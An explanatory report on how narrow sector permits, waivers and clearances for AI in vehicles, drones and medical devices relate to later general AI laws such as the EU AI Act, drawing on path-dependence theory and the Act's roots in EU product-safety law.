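# How narrow sector-specific AI authorizations shape later general AI law

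## Narrow permissions and general AI laws

Artificial intelligence (AI) was in use on roads, in airspace and in hospitals before any country had a law specifically about AI, and regulators dealt with it one field at a time. A motor vehicle department licensed test drives, an aviation agency let some drones fly beyond their pilots' sight, and a medical regulator decided which image-reading programs hospitals could buy. Each of these decisions is a sectoral authorization, meaning a permit, exemption, waiver, clearance or exclusion that allows a product or activity in one field on stated conditions. A general AI law, which lawyers also call horizontal, applies specifically to AI across many fields.

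General AI laws are recent. California's legislature passed a statute on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and Autoblog (2014) published the text of the state's first test-permit rules in May 2014. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024. Smuha (2025) writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that observers herald the Act as the first legal instrument of its kind.

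The earlier narrow rules may have influenced the general laws. Legislators could copy the narrow rules or draft general laws to fit around them. Firms and agencies could also become so used to the narrow rules that any other design would be harder to adopt, an effect called path dependence. But there may be no influence. Two laws can be similar because both deal with dangerous products, and coming first does not by itself prove that one shaped the other.

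### What a sectoral authorization decides

An authorization specifies who may act, with which product, under what conditions and under whose supervision. The agency has decided nothing outside that scope.

California's permits for testing self-driving cars are an example of a narrow permission. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues them under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* to manufacturers, which must do the testing themselves. A manufacturer must list every vehicle and its driving software version, show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and test the vehicles under controlled conditions before they go on public roads. A test driver must sit at the wheel unless the company holds a separate permit for driverless tests. The permit lasts two years, and the company may not charge the public for rides in test vehicles. The DMV adopted this text on 28 April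 2026, in a revision that also lifted a ban on autonomous vehicles over 10,001 pounds (Insurance Journal, *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*, 2026). The 2014 rules already required the manufacturer to do its own testing, with a driver it had certified.

A permit is the ordinary way to do something that the law forbids without one. A waiver releases one applicant from a rule that still binds everyone else. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates small drones under its Part 107 rules, and its *Part 107 Waivers* describes a waiver as a document that approves flights "outside the limitations of a regulation". The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) exempts one operator in Philadelphia from the duty to keep the drone in sight and from the limits on flying over people and moving vehicles. The operator must meet 34 conditions, including restrictions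 on which drone models it may fly, a weight limit of 0.88 pounds for flights over people, and a programmed return home if the signal fails. The waiver runs from May 2025 to September 2028, and the FAA may cancel it at any time.

Medical regulators more often use clearance, a finding that a particular product may go on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The FDA (2025) cleared Scaida BrainCT-ICH this way on 25 November, comparing it with another AI program for the same task, alerting radiologists to suspected bleeding in the brain. The maker tested the software on 294 past scans from three US institutions but ran no clinical trial. The program detected about 87% of the bleeds and correctly left unflagged about 89%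 of the scans without one. The clearance covers only moving urgent scans up the queue, for patients aged 22 and over. It doesn't cover diagnosis, and radiologists must still read the full images.

An exclusion, by contrast, takes a whole class of products out of the regulator's reach. Congress did this for some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed certain software functions from the legal definition of a medical device, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software must meet four criteria to qualify. One rules out programs that analyze medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so the brain-scan program above could not have used this route. Another, quoted by the law firm Hooper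 Lundy, is that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it. Excluded software needs no device clearance and has no permit holder, expiry date, or product-specific FDA conditions.

All four decisions are limited in scope. A California test permit does not replace any other license a company may need, the Philadelphia waiver leaves state and local law in place, and the FDA warned the maker of the brain-scan program that clearance does not establish compliance with other federal laws. The decisions also do not cover AI in neighboring activities. For example, a carmaker with a test permit needs nothing from the DMV to screen job applicants with an algorithm. Such gaps were one reason for the EU's general law. Smuha writes that the EU wanted to address harms to health, safety and fundamental rights that existing legislation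 did not sufficiently cover. The EU also feared that its member states would each write their own AI rules and split the European market.

### The general laws and what came before them

In 2023, while the EU's law was still a draft, the Carnegie Endowment distinguished between a horizontal approach, in which one comprehensive regulation covers the many effects of AI, and a vertical approach, in which different applications have separate regulations. It found neither approach in pure form, though the EU leaned horizontal and China leaned vertical.

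A general AI law applies across fields, but it need not impose duties on every AI system. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 bans some practices, places its main safety duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, and sets lighter transparency duties for others, such as chatbots. It also covers general-purpose AI models. Systems outside these categories face no new requirements.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is narrower still in its heavier duties, which concentrate on "high-impact" AI. The definition, available in English in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten areas of use and allows more to be added by decree. It relies on existing statutes to define several of these areas, such as the Medical Devices Act and the Digital Medical Products Act for medical devices and the Traffic Safety Act for transport. The Future of Privacy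 Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* describes the duties of operators of high-impact systems, which include having a risk management plan, providing human oversight and explaining results within technical limits.

Taiwan's AI Basic Act has only 20 clauses (Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford, *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, 2026), and most of them address the government. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the act puts no immediate operational duties on private companies. The digital ministry is to draw up a scheme for classifying risks, and sector regulators will then write the detailed rules. Tseng and Cheng confirm that sector matters stay with the sector regulators (*The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, 2026). In May 2026 the cabinet announced the committee that will oversee the work (Taipei Times, 2026).

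The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), drops the duty to prevent discrimination and covers only automated tools used in "consequential decisions", according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Whether it is still a general AI law is debatable. Its definition is wider than AI, since it includes any technology that computes an output from personal data to help decide something about a person, but the law applies only to decisions in listed fields, such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Because it covers so many sectors, it belongs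 with the general laws, though as a borderline case.

| General law | Dates | Sector rules already in place | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adoption 13 June 2024; in force 1 August 2024 | Common product-safety method of 2008; vehicle and aviation regulations from 2008 to 2019 | Smuha |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passage 26 December 2024; promulgation 21 January 2025; in effect 22 January 2026 | Medical Devices Act, Digital Medical Products Act, Traffic Safety Act and others | Future of Privacy Forum; CSET |
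| Taiwan's AI Basic Act | Passage 23 December 2025; in force 14 January 2026 | Existing law in fields such as finance, health and employment, due for review by January 2028 | Baker McKenzie; Tseng and Cheng |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Signature 17 May 2024; repeal 14 May 2026, before its duties began | Insurance law on algorithms and predictive models; bank supervision | Colorado General Assembly; Morrison Foerster |
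| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Signature 14 May 2026; duties from 1 January 2027 | As for the 2024 act | Colorado General Assembly |

### Four ways a sector rule can relate to a general law

A general law may use an older sector rule as a template, copying its structure, test or procedure. The best evidence for copying is a statement by the legislators, and the AI Act contains one. In its ninth recital (an introductory paragraph that gives reasons), they align the rules for high-risk systems with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common method for product safety law. Smuha accordingly calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart". Resemblance alone is much weaker evidence. California's 2026 testing rules require a manufacturer to describe its "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and the AI Act also requires risk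 management and technical documentation. But the California rules came two years after the Act, so they cannot have been its model.

Legislators may instead carve a sector out of the general law. The AI Act does this in part for cars and aircraft, whose makers meet AI requirements only through their own sector law. A carve-out shows a sector rule's influence only if that rule was the reason for the carve-out. South Korea exempts AI used solely for national defense or security, but many legislatures would make that exception whatever rules the military already had.

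Under deemed compliance, the sector remains under the general law, but its own rules count as sufficient. The South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offered this to operators that had already taken identical or similar measures under another law, and the ministry gave the Digital Medical Products Act as an example. Colorado's 2024 act was more generous to insurers, treating them as fully compliant if they were subject to the state's insurance rules on algorithms and predictive models. The 2026 law exempts certain entities only to the extent that they comply with their other legal obligations.

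Finally, sector rules may stand in place of a general law. China was the main example in 2023, when the Carnegie Endowment compared it with the EU. It had issued separate regulations for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, with a shared registry where developers file their algorithms. Carnegie said such rules could become building blocks for a broader law, as had happened with Chinese internet regulation before the Cybersecurity Law. This relation is the hardest to prove, because a country may lack a general AI law when its sector rules seem adequate, its legislature is deadlocked, or its lawmakers fear burdening an industry. Taiwan is an intermediate case because it has a general act, but sector regulators will write the working rules.

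One law can combine several of these relations. The EU AI Act, for example, takes its method from product safety law but largely excludes cars and aircraft.

### Legal tools that connect the two

Sector rules and general laws often influence each other through secondary instruments, and the choice of instrument affects how easily a government can change its policy.

- A delegated act is a binding rule with which the European Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of an EU law, under a power in that law.
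- An implementing act is a binding EU rule, usually from the Commission, that makes countries apply an EU law in a uniform way.
- A presidential or enforcement decree does similar work in South Korea, where it supplies details such as the criteria for high-impact AI.
- A harmonized standard is a technical specification from Europe's standards bodies, and a company that follows it benefits from a presumption that it meets the matching legal requirements.
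- Agency guidance sets out how a regulator reads the law, as when the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support software in January 2026.
- A "without prejudice" clause leaves other laws in force beside the new one, as the AI Act does for data protection, employment and product safety law.
- A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which some legal rules are relaxed for a limited time; the AI Act provides for sandboxes in every member state.
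- Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law.

### Permissions for AI and older law that AI inherited

Some, but not all, of the sector rules that influenced a general AI law were about AI. Those that target automated systems directly include California's test permits, Estonia's early permission for road tests of self-driving cars, China's algorithm regulations, and Colorado's insurance rules on predictive models. The FDA's predetermined change control plans, which list future software changes that the agency approves along with a device, matter most for AI that its makers keep retraining.

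Most of the EU material concerns older and broader product rules. Type approval (the official approval of a vehicle design before copies of it may be sold), aviation certification and the common method for product safety all long predate self-driving software. The AI Act's use of the New Legislative Framework, which is product law, is well documented, but it does not show that any permission for AI shaped the Act.

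American clearance of medical AI also relies on older law. Most AI devices use the 510(k) route, which rests on device legislation from 1976. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* (2026) covers a study that found 1,376 of the 1,430 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices through 2025 came through that route. Two of the examples above are harder to classify. The Cures Act exclusion applies to decision support software whether or not it uses AI, and the Philadelphia drone waiver mainly concerns where the pilot stands, what the drone weighs and who watches the airspace.

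## How an early rule makes later alternatives costlier

The 1976 legislation behind the FDA's 510(k) clearances may have lasted because it works well, or because so many companies and officials had built their work around it that Congress could no longer replace it easily. The second explanation relies on path dependence, a theory that came to law from economics and political science. Legal scholars Almada and Petit have applied it to the EU AI Act.

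### Increasing returns

Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) distinguishes two meanings of path dependence. In the loose sense, earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. In the strict sense, which Pierson adopts, each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative becomes more costly. Economists call this increasing returns.

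A simple urn model shows how early events can matter more than later ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw changes the red share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share eventually settles at a level that depends mostly on the early draws, which were largely luck. In real cases, the outcome that wins may be worse than one that lost.

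The economist W. Brian Arthur identified four conditions that produce this pattern in technology: set-up costs are high, so users stick with one option; people get better at using what they already have; each user gains when others choose the same thing; and people back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. The economist Douglass North extended the argument to institutions, and Pierson extended it to politics.

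Pierson expects early choices to be harder to reverse in politics than in markets. An unhappy customer can go to a competitor, but a company that dislikes a law cannot choose another one without leaving the country. Politics also has no prices, so it is harder to tell which policies are failing. People in authority can rewrite the rules in their own favor. Legislators often make laws hard to undo on purpose, since their rivals may soon be in power. And a politician who replaces a working system faces the drawbacks now, while the benefits may come after someone else has taken office.

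### What a sector permission leaves behind

To get a permit, a company has to produce test records, software inventories and proof of insurance, and set up a team to deal with the agency. This spending is usually called sunk costs, but Pierson considers the term unfortunate. To an economist, a sunk cost is money that is gone and should not affect the next decision. Compliance work is different because the company can use the same records and procedures for its next application, whereas a new law would require fresh spending before the company got any benefit. The prospect of that new spending, more than the money already spent, holds the company to the old rule.

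Agency staff also learn from applying a rule. An FDA reviewer who has compared many devices with their predecessors can do the next comparison faster, and a new AI regulator would begin without that skill. In *Foundations for the Future*, a paper on institutions for governing AI, Stix (2021) observes that governments often respond to unexpected events with existing institutions and legal texts because that is quicker than developing new ones. But Stix adds that building a new institution can take less time and political goodwill than reforming an old one. Staff experience therefore gives the old rule an advantage only if the agency can adapt to the new task.

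A permission also gives the companies that benefit from it something to lose. Companies that had to organize to obtain it have already paid to set up an association and hire its lawyers, and have agreed on a position. The association is still there when a legislature takes up a general AI law. Associations can last a long time. Pierson cites a study by Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades. Trade associations don't have mass memberships, so this is only an analogy. Companies that a permit scheme kept out of the market may never form a lobby.

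The last source of persistence is shared vocabulary. When an agency defines a term, lawyers put it in contracts, insurers use it to set prices and other legislators refer to it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, takes its definitions from sector statutes, so anyone who rewrites those statutes must now consider the effect on the AI law. In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, Bell calls this embeddedness, meaning that the room for change depends heavily on how many parts of the legal system rely on a given approach.

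The strength of these sources varies by type of authorization. The Philadelphia drone waiver covers a single operator, so it should have little lasting effect. California's test permits have more holders but soon expire. A clearance system with more than a thousand products has a lot of paperwork and many reviewers and interested firms. An exclusion, such as the one for clinical decision support software, creates no files or examiners, but every company that benefits from it has a reason to defend it.

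### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a legislature must choose between extending an old sector rule to AI and writing a purpose-built law. The purpose-built law is worth 50 more than the extension, in whatever unit the legislature uses. Switching costs 10 for drafting and set-up, plus 0.05 for each product the sector regulator has already approved, since each needs some fresh check. With n approved products, switching is worthwhile if 50 is greater than 10 + 0.05n, so there must be fewer than 800 approved products.

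| Products already approved | Cost of switching | Net gain from switching | Net gain if the fresh check costs 0.01 per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| 800 | 50 | 0 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 60 | −10 | 30 |

The new law is equally good in every row. If the regulator approves 100 products a year, the legislature has eight years to act. After that, keeping the old rule is the correct decision given the costs at the time. The loss is visible only in comparison with the first row, where the same law would have brought a net gain of 40.

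When politicians focus on the near term, the chance to replace an early rule ends sooner. Suppose the gain of 50 from switching arrives evenly over ten years, while the full switching cost is due at once. With 200 products approved, a politician who counts only the two years before the next election sees a gain of 10 against a cost of 20 and keeps the old rule, even though switching would bring the public a net gain of 30.

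Legislators can also make a switch worthwhile again, as the last column shows. If a transitional clause lets approved products keep most of their old paperwork, so that each costs 0.01 to move, switching is worthwhile with up to 4,000 products. The number of approvals is therefore of little use without the cost of moving each product. Some FDA-cleared AI devices, for instance, will leave the market anyway, and others will change so much that they would need a new review under any law.

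### Precedent and gradual change

Common law courts treat earlier decisions as binding or at least weighty, a doctrine called stare decisis, so path dependence is built into their work. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* identifies three forms of it. The first is increasing returns, in which each decision raises the probability that the next will take a particular form. Following precedent also saves judges effort, as Sourgens (2016) explains in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, a reply to Hathaway. The second form is evolutionary, with long periods of small adjustments broken by short bursts of rapid change, and the law usually somewhat behind society. The third is sequencing, in which the order of choices affects the result.

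The order of votes can change which law passes even when legislators' preferences stay the same. In a hypothetical legislature, three equal blocs rank sector rules, a general AI law and no AI rules. The first bloc prefers them in that order. The second prefers the general law, then no rules, then sector rules. The third prefers no rules, then sector rules, then the general law. If the first vote is between sector rules and no rules, the second and third blocs choose no rules, and the first and second blocs then choose the general law over no rules. If the first vote is between the general law and no rules, the first and second blocs choose the general law, and the first and third blocs then choose sector rules over it.

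Hathaway's argument applies only partly to sector permissions, because a statute or permit does not bind a later legislature the way a precedent binds a lower court. It fits American medical device clearance best, because new devices are compared with older ones, so earlier decisions shape later ones much as precedents do.

Hathaway argues that courts should relax stare decisis where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. Sourgens defends slow legal change because predictable law lets property owners plan, and because delay gives the legal system time to absorb new circumstances. A company that has spent years working toward an approval could make the same argument against a sudden switch to a general AI law.

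Old rules can also change a great deal without being repealed. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* describes four kinds of change, three of which leave the old rules in place. In displacement, new rules replace the old. In layering, legislators add rules on top of or beside the old ones. In drift, the text stays the same, but its effect changes because circumstances have changed and nobody updates it. In conversion, officials or others reinterpret the old text to serve a new purpose.

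How an old rule changes depends on how easily its defenders can block change and how much discretion it leaves to the people who interpret and enforce it. Where blocking is easy, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering if there is little discretion and drift if there is a lot. Where blocking is hard, they expect displacement if there is little discretion and conversion if there is a lot.

A general AI law that adds duties to existing product safety law is a case of layering. A traffic rule written for human drivers drifts if it stays the same when software starts driving. An agency converts an old definition of a medical device when it reads the definition to cover a diagnostic program. Where permit holders can block repeal, legislators will more likely build around a permit than abolish it. Permit holders may still lose their advantage eventually because, as Mahoney and Thelen point out, small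 additions can accumulate into a large change. They give the example of a school system that adds vouchers and over time undermines its neighborhood schools.

### Borson and Xu on cars, aircraft and medical devices

Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, apply the theory to machines that act without a human operator. They argue that regulators will treat self-driving cars as cars and diagnostic AI as a medical device, and that these sector-specific approaches will probably matter more than any law common to all autonomous systems. A new approach needs information, money and training, and its supporters must persuade others to adopt it. Adapting the old one takes less of all this, even if the result is worse.

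To predict what the rules for a given machine will look like, they describe the existing rules at three levels.

- The regulator may be national, such as the FAA, or a US state, or a larger body such as the EU. Smaller jurisdictions can respond better to local needs but tend to produce a patchwork of rules.
- The mechanism may be a non-binding standard, an insurer's conditions, tort law (the law of liability for harm to others) or a specific binding standard. A binding standard can prescribe a design, set an outcome and leave the means open, or merely require disclosure.
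- Enforcement may rely on publicity about offenders, certification by the manufacturer itself, certification by a government, or lawsuits by people who have suffered harm.

Borson and Xu then compare three sectors in the United States and Europe.

| Sector | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The FAA has near-exclusive control; it mixes design and outcome standards and certifies aircraft itself | The EU's aviation agency sets standards and certifies designs; member states certify crews and keep ultimate control of airspace |
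| Cars | Federal standards, mostly about design, cover the vehicle, and makers certify themselves; states license drivers; tort law fills gaps | Mostly UN standards; a national authority certifies each model; countries regulate driving; tort law fills gaps |
| Medical devices | The FDA demands more evidence as risk rises and reviews riskier devices before sale | Makers certify low-risk devices themselves; accredited private bodies check the rest |

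Some agencies have acknowledged borrowing from existing rules to regulate new technology. The FAA explicitly based its proposed airworthiness criteria for drones over 55 pounds on those for piloted aircraft. The European aviation agency said its existing certification standards would be the model for autonomous flight. In medicine, the FDA used its existing procedure for new types of device to approve two machine-learning tools, IDx-DR for diabetic eye disease and QuantX for breast abnormalities.

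To show that the starting point changes the rule, Borson and Xu work out what one requirement, that a machine must fail safely, would become in different settings. For aircraft, they expect the FAA to set a required outcome and check for it during design certification. A drone that loses contact with its operator might have to carry out a predetermined action, and the maker would prove by tests or analysis that it does. Non-binding guidance would describe acceptable ways to comply.

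For cars, the same idea is split among several authorities. The federal transportation department could require equipment, such as a camera together with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), or limit self-driving functions to certain roads and weather. Either way, makers would probably certify their own compliance. California already requires them to describe how a vehicle reacts when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and enforces this through its permits. A court might also find a maker negligent because its software failed to notice an inattentive driver. Car engineers may therefore learn what the law required only after a crash, whereas engineers designing for the FAA face a test before approval.

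Borson and Xu carry out this exercise only for American aircraft and cars, not for European or medical cases. Their European material does include some fail-safe rules, such as a German bill that would require self-driving cars to be able to put themselves into a lower-risk state. Much of the exercise is also forecast, and they say their method rests on descriptive and predictive judgment rather than formal proof.

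Their study supports a claim about sector regulators better than one about general AI laws. An agency with the same staff and statute will naturally handle a new product much as it handled the last one. They expected general AI laws to borrow from existing structures and, in heavily regulated fields such as aviation, largely to add requirements to the rules already in place. They had already seen the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so the Act is not an independent test of that prediction.

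They also say their theory works for gradual improvements, such as more capable autopilots, but poorly for technologies with no close predecessor. For those, judges may have to work out broad principles case by case, or regulators may force old assumptions onto machines that do not fit them, for instance by requiring a human operator where a machine would do better without one. They suggest regulatory sandboxes as a remedy.

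### Objections to the theory

Under the loose definition, path dependence can explain too much. If a general AI law resembles an earlier sector rule, a proponent can say that drafters stayed on the path, and if it differs, that they reacted against it. Pierson chose the strict definition to avoid this. Under it, anyone claiming path dependence must identify what made the old rule increasingly hard to abandon, such as paperwork, staff, lobbies or vocabulary. The claim fails if abandoning the rule was not getting harder.

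Even then, a rule may persist simply because it is good. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it makes little sense to call an outcome inefficient if nobody could have known at the time that another choice was better. If somebody did know, they argued, investors would usually back the better option for its long-run returns. Pierson grants that this argument has considerable merit for companies choosing technologies but thinks it has little force for institutions, because nobody can patent a better regulatory system or raise venture capital for one. His reply is persuasive in showing that bad rules can survive, but it leaves open whether any particular old rule is bad.

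A shared legal tradition is a more serious problem for tracing the origins of AI law. The EU wrote its vehicle rules, device rules and AI Act with similar institutions, lawyers and drafting habits, so these laws would look alike even if the people who wrote the later ones had never read the earlier ones. Shared engineering practice can also produce similarities, because companies tested products and kept technical files before regulators told them to, and rules in many fields reflect that.

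Legislators and regulators also abandon old rules, and Bell stresses that law does break with its past. Pierson explains that the British government could move the country to the metric system because the cost of switching was fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move at the same time, which a government can arrange. By that reasoning, a legislature could replace a sector's terminology more easily than it could recheck thousands of approved products. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act before the duties began, when no products had been approved under it. That fits Pierson's explanation, although a legislature might drop an unpopular law at any stage. California lifted its ban on heavy autonomous vehicles in 2026 but kept the surrounding permit system, which is closer to what Mahoney and Thelen would expect.

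### Tests for influence

Five kinds of evidence help to separate real influence from these other explanations.

A sector rule can have shaped a general AI law only if it came first, though coming first doesn't prove that it did. Draft dates matter as well as adoption dates, because legislators read one another's proposals. The European Commission published its AI Act proposal in April 2021, three years before the Act was adopted, so a 2022 rule in another country could already have drawn on it.

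The more unusual a match between two texts, the stronger the evidence that one borrowed from the other. A cross-reference, a copied definition or the same odd sequence of steps is much stronger evidence than a common phrase such as "risk management". Both texts may still have a common source, such as an international technical standard.

Drafters' statements, such as the AI Act's ninth recital, should be read with some caution, because drafters may cite a familiar model to make a new law look less alarming. They also have little reason to record that they kept an old rule because replacing it was too much trouble, so their silence is weak evidence that this wasn't a reason.

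The positions of affected firms are often better evidence of path dependence in the strict sense than the legal text is. If approvals have made change costly, companies that hold them should defend the old approval route in consultations and lobbying, while companies without them should care less or want something else. If approval holders ask for the new law, compliance costs probably aren't keeping the old one in place. A firm may also defend a sector rule merely because it is lenient, so researchers need to check both its stated reasons and its actual costs.

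The last test is to compare places that had the early rule with places that lacked it. If a country that never issued test permits for self-driving cars adopts much the same general AI law as one that did, the permits were probably not the cause. But there are few general AI laws to compare, and their drafters borrow from other countries, so a country's law can reflect a foreign sector rule that the country never had. Pierson recognizes the problem of few cases and many possible causes, and one remedy Pierson suggests is to look at the stages between the early rule and the later law. If the permits shaped the law, there should be traces, such as a request from permit holders, an official's memo or a clause that changed between drafts.

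## Extending product approval to high-risk AI in the European Union

The EU AI Act's drafters named the New Legislative Framework as their model and followed its procedure almost step for step. It is unclear whether any authorization written for AI also contributed to the design.

### How the EU approves products

Early EU product laws set out technical details in the legislation itself. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the AI Act proposal, this changed in 1985 with the "New Approach". Laws then contained only broad goals, called essential requirements, and technical standards supplied the details. In 2008 the EU added common rules on checking products before sale and supervising them afterwards, creating the New Legislative Framework. More than 20 sectors used it by 2021.

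For example, EU law requires that toys for children under three have no parts that a child could swallow or inhale. This essential requirement sets the result but lets the maker choose how to achieve it. A harmonized standard provides a specific test, in which any part that fits inside a cylinder of a set size fails. Makers may ignore the standard, but they then lose the presumption of compliance and must justify their own method.

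The next step is the conformity assessment. A toy maker can do this itself if it has followed standards covering every relevant hazard. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which is an outside assessor, usually private, whose competence a national authority has checked. The maker then puts the CE mark on the toy and may sell it anywhere in the EU without asking each country for approval. National market surveillance authorities can inspect toys on sale and order unsafe ones off the market.

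High-risk AI goes through the same procedure, as Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*.

| Step | Where it reappears in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Essential requirements | Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Harmonized standards | Article 40, with the same presumption; under Article 41 the Commission may write "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate |
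| Conformity assessment | Article 43: by an outside body for some systems, by the provider itself for most others |
| Notified bodies | Articles 28 to 39: each member state has an authority that vets them |
| CE marking | Article 48 |
| Market surveillance | Articles 72 to 84: the provider monitors its system in use, and national authorities can investigate it |

The AI Act's requirements are as general as those for toys. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, so a developer needs a standard to know what to measure. Supervisors have more to inspect than they would with a toy. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025), an authority that suspects a breach can obtain the technical documentation and a copy of the system's code. It can then order corrections, remove the system from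 the market or fine the company.

### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

Article 6(1) applies when an AI system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a law listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Section A of the annex, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, lists laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in these products. Section B lists other product laws, such as those on cars, trains, marine equipment and drones. For AI in these products, the requirements apply only through the relevant sector law.

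When legislators adopted the Act, they divided the two sections by legal method, not by how dangerous a product was or how much AI it contained. According to the European Commission's impact assessment, transport had stayed outside the framework because its laws still contain detailed technical requirements, either for public policy reasons or because they rely on international agreements that the EU cannot change alone. In 2026 legislators departed from this division by moving machinery, whose law follows the framework, to Section B.

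Article 6(2) covers the high-risk uses that Annex III lists under eight headings, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and other essential services, law enforcement and migration. Most of these fields had no approval procedure for the software involved. A provider of recruitment software, for example, must now assess its own system and affix the CE mark used for physical products such as lifts. Lewis and colleagues report that self-certification is enough for all the listed uses except remote biometric identification.

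As an example of the product route, suppose the maker of a diagnostic brain-scan program like the one the FDA cleared in November 2025 wants to sell it in Europe.

1. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 treats software with a medical purpose as a device. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher.
2. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must take part in the conformity assessment. The maker would need one even if the AI Act did not exist.
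3. Both conditions of Article 6(1) are now met: the program is a product under a law in Annex I, and that law demands an outside assessment. The program is therefore high-risk.
4. Under Article 43(3) the maker follows the medical device procedure, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements within it. The program ends up with a single CE mark.

The medical device rules already determine how dangerous the program is, so no AI regulator has to decide. A class I device, which makers may generally certify themselves, would not become high-risk by this route. The EU could therefore change the reach of the AI Act without amending it. If legislators moved diagnostic software down to class I, Article 6(1) would no longer cover it. The general law continues to depend on decisions made in the sector, which is a stronger connection than a copied procedure.

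### From the robotics resolution to the 2021 proposal

In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), an early request for legislation, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on robots and AI. Parliament wanted to begin with civil liability, which determines who pays when a robot causes damage.

The resolution covers the same fields in which regulators were issuing early permissions. Members said that the car industry most urgently needed common rules, and that differing national approaches would hold back automated transport. For drones, they asked the Commission to examine a compulsory tracking and identification system, and referred to existing aviation law for safety. For medical robots, they insisted that a human surgeon must plan the treatment and make the final decision. They also wanted safe procedures for testing new devices before the Medical Device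 Regulation took effect.

In each of these passages, members asked for better rules in that field but did not offer the field's rules as a model for AI in general. When they discussed liability, however, they suggested compulsory insurance like that for motor vehicles as one possible solution, with a fund to cover damage that no policy paid for. The AI Act contains no such scheme.

Other parts of the resolution are closer to the Act. Members said a robot should need testing, certification and market approval in only one member state, followed by effective market surveillance, and they wanted common technical standards. But EU product law already had these features, so the similarity is not evidence that the resolution influenced the Act. Members also noted that the United States, Japan, China and South Korea were considering or taking action on robots and AI, but they did not name any foreign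 rule as a model in that passage.

At first the Commission did not want a new law. According to Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act*, it instead appointed 52 experts in 2018 to write voluntary ethics guidelines. The April 2019 guidelines contained seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. Two months later the group recommended new legal safeguards. Within weeks, Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become Commission president, promised legislation, though Smuha and Yeung say that nobody will ever know whether the recommendations prompted her promise.

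The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed duties for high-risk AI and a check before sale to enforce them. Smuha and Yeung trace the duties to the seven requirements and the check to the New Legislative Framework. The Commission wanted to make this check part of the assessments that already existed for many products, and to create similar assessments for AI that had none. It also saw gaps in existing law. Product rules concentrated on the moment of sale, but AI could change afterwards. It was unclear whether the rules covered software sold on its own, except in a few sectors such as medicine, where such software already counted as a device.

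The White Paper also contained a different test for high risk. An application would normally be high-risk only if both its sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and its particular use were risky. Hospital appointment software would not be high-risk because its use is not risky. Recruitment and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector.

The April 2021 proposal replaced the list of risky sectors with the two routes that remain in the Act, one through existing product laws and one through listed uses. The Commission's impact assessment compared five options: a voluntary label, a sectoral "ad-hoc" approach that would leave AI to sector legislation, a horizontal law for high-risk AI, the same law with voluntary codes for other AI, and a horizontal law for all AI. The Commission chose the fourth.

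### What the drafters took from sector law

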